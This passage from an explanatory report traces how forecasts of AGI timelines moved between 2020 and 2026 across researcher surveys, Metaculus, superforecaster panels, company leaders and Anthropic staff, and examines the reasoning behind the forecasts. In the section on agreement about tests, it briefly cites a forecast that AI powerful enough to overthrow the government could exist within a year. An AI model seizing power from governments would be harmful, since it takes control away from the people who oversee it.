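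Adamczewski's reanalysis moved the headline date from 2047 to 2073 using the same survey answers. That 26-year change is twice the 13-year shortening that made the 2023 survey famous. Anyone who compared 2073 with the 2022 forecast of 2060 would wrongly conclude that researchers had lengthened their timelines. Adamczewski's date is no more authoritative than the original, because he had only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions was an improvement and very low confidence that the median was better than the average.

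His analysis also casts doubt on using any single date. A quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL, estimates for 2080 and 2100 clustered near either zero or certainty, so a date in the middle represents few people's views.

Most readers see only the earlier of the survey's two published dates, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

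### When the forecasters change

A change in who participates can shift a forecast just as much. Suppose five people expect AGI in 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, so their median is 2050. If two newcomers join and forecast 2030 and 2032, the median moves ten years earlier, to 2040, even though none of the original five changed their forecast.

Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which makes the effect stronger. Counting from the oldest, the *n*th forecast has a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. The two newcomers then have about 47% of the total weight, and the weighted median is 2035. If the people who forecast 2060 and 2070 now withdraw, it falls to 2032. The group's forecast has then moved 18 years, although nobody has revised their own. Real Metaculus users enter whole probability curves instead of single years, but the effect is similar. Metaculus illustrates its rules with three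 forecasters who never revise their answers, while the community prediction falls from 70% to 50% as one joins and another leaves.

The weakly general AI question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020, 747 by spring 2023 and 1,663 by July 2025, so at least 97% of the July 2025 forecasters joined after early 2020. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. Excitement over a new model could bring in more of them just as existing users react to the same news, though newcomers do not necessarily have shorter timelines.

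### Following the same people

One way around this problem is to track individuals' forecasts over time. In spring 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch published *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts repeated forecasts by well-known researchers and forecasters. The chart has 15 entries, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Greenblatt, Bengio, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. Two entries are groups, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself.

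Most of these forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025, although the researcher Tamay Besiroglu did not. During 2025 several moved later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, moved earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new forecast moved earlier. New people joining therefore does not fully explain the main turns in the trend.

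The chart also has weaknesses. FutureSearch looked for forecasts of when most purely cognitive work could be automated with better quality, speed and cost than human labour, but it accepted fairly loose matches, such as the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*. Some people also changed their definition between forecasts. To make the chart readable, FutureSearch rounded all the forecasts to four dates, and it often had to guess their uncertainty ranges. The sample is small, and at least three of its members worked on *AI 2027* together, so their forecasts are hardly independent. People who looked at the evidence in early 2026 and saw no reason to publish a new date do not count among those who updated.

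### Forecasts with conditions attached

A forecast can also move because the forecaster adopts a new assumption, such as the AI Futures Project's condition from August 2026 that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If someone gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will delay it beyond then, their overall chance is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, and their median is later than 2028. Adopting the assumption brings their median forward to the end of 2028, even though their beliefs about the technology haven't changed.

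In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, and a median date of 2047 if it did. A person who held both views would put the chance of this happening by 2047 at only 40%. Their unconditional median would be later, in the year when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (because 62.5% of 80% is 50%). Comparing 2047 directly with an unconditional forecast would therefore make superforecasters seem to expect this sooner than they do.

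### The comparisons that hold up

The best comparisons use the same milestone, conditions and method, and preferably the same participants. Few records from this period meet all of these criteria.

| Comparison | What might still differ | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 researchers on HLMI, 2016 to 2019 | Little, but the sample is small | 2062 | 2076 |
| AI researchers on HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | Respondents | 2060 | 2047 |
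| AI researchers on FAOL, 2022 to 2023 | Respondents | 2164 | 2116 |
| Metaculus on general AI, spring 2022 to spring 2023 | Forecasters | Mid-2057 | October 2031 |
| Metaculus on general AI, spring 2023 to October 2025 | Forecasters | October 2031 | October 2033 |
| Kokotajlo on the Automated Coder, January to April 2026 | Little | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland on the Automated Coder, January to April 2026 | Little | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
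| Kokotajlo on the Superhuman AI Researcher, August to November 2026 | Little | End of 2028 | 2027 |

Timelines shortened between 2022 and 2023 in both the surveys and the Metaculus forecasts, on questions whose meaning barely changed. New participants may have exaggerated the Metaculus shift, but they probably don't explain the survey results. The shift in early 2026 is smaller in years but easier to interpret, because the same people forecast the same milestone a few months apart.

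The harder Metaculus question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), also had a long plateau. In spring 2023, the forecast date was about eight and a half years away. The wait shortened to about six years in early 2025, then lengthened to eight years by October 2025, when the forecast was October 2033. Over the whole two and a half years, the forecast date moved later almost as fast as time passed.

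No large group of researchers has answered the same question both before GPT-3 and in 2026. The closest thing to a consistent record over that whole period comes from individuals such as Kokotajlo, whose median moved from about 2050 to the late 2020s, but he also changed the milestone he was forecasting.

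## Which communities moved, and where they still disagree

People who work on AI safety have shortened their timelines the most since 2020, and several of their best-known forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. AI researchers and superforecasters have shortened theirs too, but the latest median forecasts from large panels are still around the middle of the century. The groups largely agree about what AI can do now and how it will score on tests in the near future, but they disagree about how soon those abilities will let AI replace workers.

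### The groups at four dates

The table shows each group's median year unless otherwise noted. A dash means the group has no comparable forecast from around that date.

| Group | 2020 | 2023 | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2060, human-level machine intelligence (2019 survey) | 2047, HLMI | — | — |
| Metaculus users | 2050, weakly general AI | 2031, general AI | 2030 or 2031, general AI | 2033, general AI (October 2025) |
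| Superforecasters | — | 25% chance by about 2029, general AI (Samotsvety) | — | 2047, LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| LEAP experts | — | — | — | 2050, LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| AI safety community | About 2050, transformative AI (Cotra) | 2027 and 2038, AGI (Kokotajlo and Lifland, January 2024) | 2028 and 2031, AGI (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 2027, Superhuman AI Researcher (Kokotajlo and Lifland) |
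| AI company leaders and staff | About 2035, AGI (OpenAI staff) | — | 2026 or 2027, AI better than almost all humans at almost everything (Amodei) | 91% expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Anthropic staff) |
| US public | 54% chance by 2028, high-level machine intelligence (GovAI) | — | — | 39% expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 |

Samotsvety is a team of especially successful forecasters who follow AI closely. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025.

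In early 2025, 80,000 Hours compared five groups by the year by which each gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. The leaders of AI companies said 2026, Metaculus users 2027, Samotsvety about 2029, published AI researchers about 2032, and the 33 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament about 2047. Samotsvety and the superforecasters used the same definition of AGI, but their dates were 18 years apart. Timing may explain part of the gap, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety moved its dates earlier between 2022 and 2023. Samotsvety's members had also thought much more about AI than the superforecasters had. 80,000 Hours considered none of the five groups very reliable and concluded that expert opinion could neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

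### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP surveys the same people every month and will continue through 2028. When it started, its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Just over half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

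Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AGI. Its definition requires a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how well people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

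The institute asked how likely more than half of the panel would be to agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so someone with the median expert's views would give it an overall 50% chance of arriving by about 2057. That is late, but the milestone is demanding. It excludes an AI that a company keeps for its own research, or one that costs ten times as much as a person. The panel also answered before that year's Millennium Prize results and METR's report on Anthropic.

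Superforecasters appear to have raised their estimates substantially since 2022, from a 25% chance of AGI by about 2047 to an implied 40%. The comparison is rough because the forecasters and the definition of AGI are different.

LEAP also asked the same people another question twice, which gives a cleaner measure of change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

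| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts and closed about half the gap between the two groups. The level superforecasters most often considered likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 by 2026. The public hardly moved, so it fell further behind the experts.

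Most participants' answers changed little. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore found a modest rise in the average. The question concerns AI's effects by 2040, so someone could raise their answer without changing when they expect AGI.

### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies gave much earlier dates. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a later forecast of five to ten years, possibly closer to five.

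Anthropic also made an official prediction in March 2025 about "powerful AI", meaning a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks. The company's blog post said "we expect" such a system in late 2026 or early 2027, but the document it submitted to the White House's science and technology office said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Ryan Greenblatt pointed out this inconsistency in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

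Greenblatt tried to make the prediction testable. He took it to mean that AI could do almost all AI research without people, along with most scientific research and white-collar work that people can do remotely. He would consider the prediction false if AI clearly could do none of these things by the start of July 2027. In late 2025, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

His main reason was that progress would have to be far faster than the existing trends. He worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, borrowing the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, and compared the result with his own expectations:

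| | Schedule that fits Anthropic's prediction | Greenblatt's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers work about 1.8 times as fast | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| Engineers work almost 3 times as fast | June 2026 | Later than 2026 |
| AI fully automates research engineering | December 2026 | Later than 2026 |

Greenblatt also said he would raise the 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making engineers about three times as fast and usually succeeding at tasks that take several weeks. His median for the full automation of AI research would then move to around mid-2029.

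It is hard to say whether that condition was met. Outside researchers doubted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported that spring, and METR's tests could not reliably measure tasks lasting several weeks. By October, progress at Anthropic had accelerated more than Greenblatt expected, but AI still depended on people for the most important parts of model training. Anthropic is therefore behind the schedule its prediction required, although the deadline has not passed.

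Redwood Research also noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028. A goal is weaker evidence of belief than a forecast, since a company may set an ambitious date to motivate its staff.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and American adults largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), the samples were 1,334 employees from every department and 10,980 adults from an online panel.

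One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do but disagreed about the next few years:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
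| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

The last row, which concerns the present, may explain much of the disagreement about the future. Employees and the public have similar beliefs about which tasks AI can do, but employees save much more time when they use it. Park notes that when Anthropic fed their answers into an economic model, beliefs about time savings were also the largest source of difference between the groups. The median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Respondents did not forecast these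 growth rates directly, so the figures depend on Anthropic's model.

Anthropic's employees have unusual experience to draw on. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The study also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This makes it less likely that the staff's optimism is only loyalty or wishful thinking. But Anthropic has rebuilt its work around agents, and much of that work is programming, so its staff could be too optimistic about other people's jobs even if they are right about their own.

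Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about how useful AI will be than about what useful AI would do to the labour market.

The polling company repeated the public survey in late September. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, while the implied growth rate had risen only from 5.4% to 5.6%. Some of the public had apparently come to expect more from AI in science, but not much more in the economy.

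### Why Erdil still expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is a useful test case because he knows the technology well but does not expect superintelligence within a few years. In a 2025 interview, Patel described Erdil as forecasting that the full automation of remote work was about 30 years away, or roughly 2055. Erdil stressed that he meant "literally everything" a remote worker does. His November 2026 median of 2040 is about 15 years earlier, assuming both forecasts refer to roughly the same milestone.

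Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly over what he calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, companies have a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, but AI systems that do research keep finding ways to use them more efficiently. Each improvement produces better AI researchers, and the cycle continues until the field makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil told Patel there was not enough evidence to expect this with much confidence. He gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

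They agreed that this was not a huge difference in probability, yet their medians are more than a decade apart. Changing the probability of one early scenario can move a median that far. Suppose that a software-only singularity would lead to full automation by the end of 2029, and that Erdil gives it a 20% chance. For his median to be 2040, he must give automation a 37.5% chance by then in the remaining cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). If he raised the 20% to 50%, his median would move to 2029 without any other change in his beliefs.

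Erdil's older reasons for caution also help explain why he expects a slow route if the fast one fails. In a 2025 discussion with his then colleague Matthew Barnett, he relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. He argued that common sense, physical skill and the ability to pursue goals in a changing world had evolved over a very long time, so they might take longer to automate than mathematics or programming. Barnett expected AI to push US economic growth above 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35.

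Some of this difficulty has since eased, and Erdil's forecasts for 2027 reflect that. He expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

### Agreement about tests, disagreement about work

Forecasters with very different timelines often make similar predictions about the next test results. In spring 2026, LEAP's members forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Greenblatt's extrapolation from late 2025 had also given about three hours. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open, so AI reached roughly the forecast level earlier than all these forecasters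 had expected.

The groups agree less on longer-range forecasts. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at METR's old seven-month doubling time. Experts and the public must therefore have either expected the trend to slow sharply or not extrapolated it at all.

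Scientists inside and outside the AI companies have also moved closer to agreement on whether AI could speed up its own development. In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They agreed that it could happen and that governments should act, but they could do so without agreeing on a date. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, was more specific, giving a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

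The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) helps to separate the remaining disputes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, which describes three beliefs that many people in AI safety now share: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each belief combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone can accept that AI will increasingly help to build its successors and still doubt that a century of technological progress will follow in a decade.

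The dispute over AI replacing workers is mostly about how quickly it will happen. A reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that he was seeing nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel did not dispute the models' limits, but he expects automated AI research to remove them by 2030. The two could have the same experience of today's models and still disagree about that forecast. High scores on automatically marked tests are weak evidence of how quickly research will solve a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

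People who expect capable AI at about the same time can still disagree about whether it will cause mass unemployment. The Carnegie Endowment divides the debate by when people expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strongly they expect the economy to create new jobs. Amodei and Altman are among those who expect reliable AI within five to ten years and worry that job creation will be too weak. Carnegie places the investor Marc Andreessen among "the excited", and the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among "the patient".

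### How much selection explains

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, work on AI safety or forecast AI on Metaculus, so these groups would tend to give earlier dates than others even if nobody had looked at new evidence. 80,000 Hours considered this selection effect a weakness of every group that gave early dates.

LEAP's first three surveys offer some evidence that forecasts don't divide purely by profession. Computer scientists, economists, industry members and policy specialists made similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But only about a quarter of the industry members worked for the five leading AI companies, so the panel might have missed a difference between those companies and everyone else. People who agree to answer a forecasting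 survey every month may also be more alike than their professions are as a whole.

Selection cannot explain why colleagues with the same data disagree. Erdil and Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, where researchers' timelines for important milestones differed by a factor of two or three. Selection also cannot explain why individuals changed their minds, as LEAP's superforecasters and Erdil did.

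## From awaiting breakthroughs to scaling existing methods

Many forecasters moved their dates because they changed their minds about what AGI still required. Around 2019, a common view was that it would take discoveries nobody had made yet, and there is no good way to predict when those will come. By 2025, the best-known forecasts treated AGI as a point further along a trend that researchers could measure. A forecaster could then estimate a date by extrapolating the trend to that point, and had reason to revise it whenever a model did better or worse than the trend predicted.

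### Forecasts that wait for ideas

In Epoch AI's review of timeline models, the median date for AGI depends heavily on how a model represents progress. An insight-based model starts with a guess about what share of the necessary insights researchers already have and assumes that new ones will arrive at the same steady rate as major AI discoveries since 1945. Its median is after the year 3000. Davidson's model, which treats past research as a run of failed trials, has a median after 2100. Cotra's, which projects computation, has a median of 2052.

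Epoch AI thinks the very late dates mostly represent futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. The insight-based model still gives a 4% chance by 2030, because the last missing idea might come soon. Its main drawback is that forecasters have almost nothing to update on, since a better chatbot does not show how many ideas are still missing.

Few people recorded which kind of reasoning they used. Perez did in 2020, when he gave a 75% chance that AGI needed fundamental breakthroughs. The Samotsvety forecasters predicted earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. Epoch AI thinks a large factor was their shift from general base rates to models that extrapolate progress in AI.

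### How new weights move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 65% chance of arriving by 2040 if existing methods are enough, and a 10% chance if it needs a breakthrough. The forecaster gives existing methods a 20% chance of being enough. The overall chance of AGI by 2040 is:

0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 10% = 21%

A company then releases a model whose performance was four times as likely if existing methods are enough. The odds that they are enough rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or from 20% to 50%, and the forecast becomes:

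0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 10% = 37.5%

The forecast has nearly doubled, although the forecaster has not changed either the 65% or the 10% estimate. Equally strong evidence in the other direction, such as a disappointing model, would return the forecast to 21%. Forecasts can therefore shorten sharply and lengthen again, as they did on Metaculus in 2020 and 2021, without anyone discovering a new obstacle.

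For the median to be 2040, the chance that existing methods are enough would have to reach about 73%. Raising it that far from 20% takes evidence that is almost eleven times as likely if existing methods are enough as if they are not. Raising this chance further cannot push the forecast probability for 2040 above 65%, so any increase beyond that must come from changing one of the two original estimates. Cotra's 2022 revision mostly came from changing the estimates, because she lowered her bar for what a transformative system must do.

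### Three trends

Forecasters have extrapolated three main quantities since 2020, and each needs different assumptions to produce a date.

| Quantity | Prominent use | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Cotra's 2020 report | Existing methods are enough, and brains or evolution show roughly how much computation they need |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | METR and the AI Futures Project, 2025 to early 2026 | The trend continues, and some known length is enough to replace programmers |
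| Speed-up of AI research | AI Futures Project, from August 2026 | Companies' data are roughly right, and faster research will overcome the remaining obstacles |

Computation was a natural starting point for forecasts because budgets and chip prices are fairly predictable. But computation is an input, so forecasters also have to guess how much of it AGI needs. Task length measures what AI can do, so forecasters don't have to compare computers with brains. People can also check predictions based on it within a year or two. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a lecture published by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, used METR's seven-month doubling time to predict that by early 2027 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a full day's work. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably reached that level by February 2026.

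Lifland and colleagues turned to coding uplift in August 2026 because nobody knows what task length an Automated Coder (AC) would need to handle. They were less uncertain about the uplift it would need, although Kokotajlo estimated 20 and the group's full model gave 32. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, using 32 instead of 20 would delay the AC by only about three and a half months.

Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, who co-led METR's time horizon study, examined this using Anthropic's figures. If researchers spend half their time on code and cannot skip any of their other work, making the coding 20 times faster would make the whole job only 1.9 times faster, and even instant coding would just double the speed. By November, the AI Futures Project was relying more on estimates of the whole research process. One of its methods extrapolates the share of Anthropic's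 research that AI leads. According to Patel, that share rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

Each change gave forecasters a measure closer to the event they cared about, but a shorter record to extrapolate. METR's task lengths go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the coding uplift trend came from seven months of surveys at one company.

### Checking Cotra's 2020 report

In 2026, Scott Alexander checked Cotra's report against events in a post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and a comparison by John Crox.

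| Input | How the 2020 report did |
|---|---|
| Spending on training | About right |
| Price of computation | About right |
| Length of training runs | Left out |
| Algorithmic progress | Assumed about 30% a year; the actual figure was about 200% |

If better algorithms make training 30% more efficient each year, it will be 3.7 times as efficient after five years, but a 200% annual gain would make it 243 times as efficient. Alexander estimated that effective computation, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, was growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold.

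He said the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, that takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12. Correcting only the algorithmic rate would cut the 22 years to 13. This simplified calculation leaves out the report's wide range of targets and its expected slowdown in spending, but it shows how one bad input could make the forecast much too late.

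Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an older system called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, equivalent to an improvement of about 68% a year. She chose a lower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system.

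With 68%, the simplified calculation would still have given a wait of about 18 years, so the choice of study mattered at least as much as the downward adjustment. Later research found that the apparent rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings.

The biological comparisons, which drew most of the ridicule, mattered much less. Alexander found that keeping only the comparison to the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. He could not tell whether Cotra's averaging had worked as intended or by luck.

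The report was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast made in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. If Cotra had used a wide range for the rate of algorithmic progress, early dates would have received more weight, even with the same central estimate.

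A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that social pressure might have fixed the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had used a better rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only study available. She did know of one other, but it mostly predated the deep learning boom. His reply explains the low rate but does not fully answer the objection, because Cotra's 2022 revision showed that she could reasonably have chosen several other inputs differently.

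Alexander also reported that Davidson's 2023 version of the model gives AGI in 2030 when updated with Epoch AI's figures. Part of that change came from a higher estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already do. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034.

### The discoveries inside the trend

Forecasts that extrapolate algorithmic progress still depend on new ideas. Cotra's report distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible task feasible, and its yearly rate of algorithmic progress covered only the former. A forecaster who projects that rate assumes that researchers will keep having useful ideas at about the same pace, even though nobody knows what those ideas will be.

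The pace of efficiency gains is hard to measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 88% a year. That is much less than 200% a year, but their largest training runs used only about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's computation.

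Scale could explain much of the gap. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many techniques help large models much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If companies stopped building larger models, some of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms would stop too.

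### What existing methods may lack

The strongest argument that AGI still needs a breakthrough builds on Patel's 2025 argument that AI does not learn on the job. A new employee may get useful feedback only a few times a month, yet still improve. More computation can give AI more practice at work that a computer can simulate, but not another year of experience with a particular client. If AI needs thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from five, many jobs may never supply enough.

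Even after shortening his forecast in November 2026, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He also said that one of people's main advantages over AI is how quickly they master an unfamiliar video game. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, which tests this kind of learning, suggests that the gap is closing in small artificial worlds, though these are much simpler than a workplace.

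Messy work is a related problem, because it is often unclear what counts as success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks requiring judgement to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at one of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments. Training models to choose a research direction is similarly difficult, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

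Accurate forecasts of test scores cannot settle this dispute. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. They were almost as accurate on RE-Bench, whose machine learning tasks are much tidier than real research. People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as accurately overall as those who expected it later, so the two groups may disagree mainly about what the scores mean for real work.

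The survey also gave some evidence that AI was useful outside tests. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers were finding more value in AI than even these optimistic forecasters expected, although this did not require AI that learns like an employee.

### A breakthrough that arrived in time

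People who trust the trends can answer that AI has needed a breakthrough before and got one. In 2023 a sceptic could reasonably have said that language models were bad at long chains of reasoning and that making them larger would not fix this. Reasoning models then improved quickly through reinforcement learning.

Recent data show how much of that gain came from outside pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A forecaster who tracked only the loss would have missed the improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

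On broader measures, reasoning models looked like a continuation of earlier progress, or a moderate acceleration. Epoch AI (2026) credited them with helping to speed up progress on leading benchmarks in 2025. Alexander counted them as one of only two clear bends in AI's trends since about 2010. Yudkowsky had expected a paradigm shift to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, but Alexander thought this bend was too small to be that kind of shift.

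This is a good reason not to assume that every missing ability will take decades. But it is only one example, and reasoning was an unusually favourable case because computers can check answers in mathematics and programming. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether an AI is learning a job well.

Yudkowsky also gave an argument for AGI before 2050 that does not depend on existing methods being enough. He thought that if those methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. AGI could therefore come early even if it requires a breakthrough, especially when many well-funded people are looking for one.

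### What the 2026 results add

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The slowdown that worried people in 2024 had not been permanent, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pretraining was still producing gains.

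The cause of the acceleration is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power within a few months. If so, the fast pace may be temporary, and AI need not have caused it. This explanation fits the timing and would make the data better evidence for scaling than for automated research. Neither explanation shows that pretraining can teach a model to learn on the job.

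METR's finding at Anthropic is more direct evidence about automated research, but Lorica noted that much of it came from tasks with clear answers. The results in mathematics have a similar limitation. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies care more about whether a method works than whether it leads to a new theory. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If most breakthroughs are like this, a persistent AI with wide knowledge could find them. But people can more easily see which ideas belong together once someone has combined them,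 and AI's failure to design an evaluation that METR found useful suggests it still has trouble deciding what is worth trying.

The possibility of automated research changes the other half of the earlier example. Suppose the forecaster still gives even odds that AGI needs a breakthrough, but now thinks AI will help to find it. If that raises the chance of AGI by 2040 in this case from 10% to 40%, the overall forecast becomes:

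0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 40% = 52.5%

Patel's change of mind was of this kind, because he expects automated research to supply the abilities that existing models lack. That will happen only if AI can do the research before it has those abilities.

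## Herding and deference among forecasters

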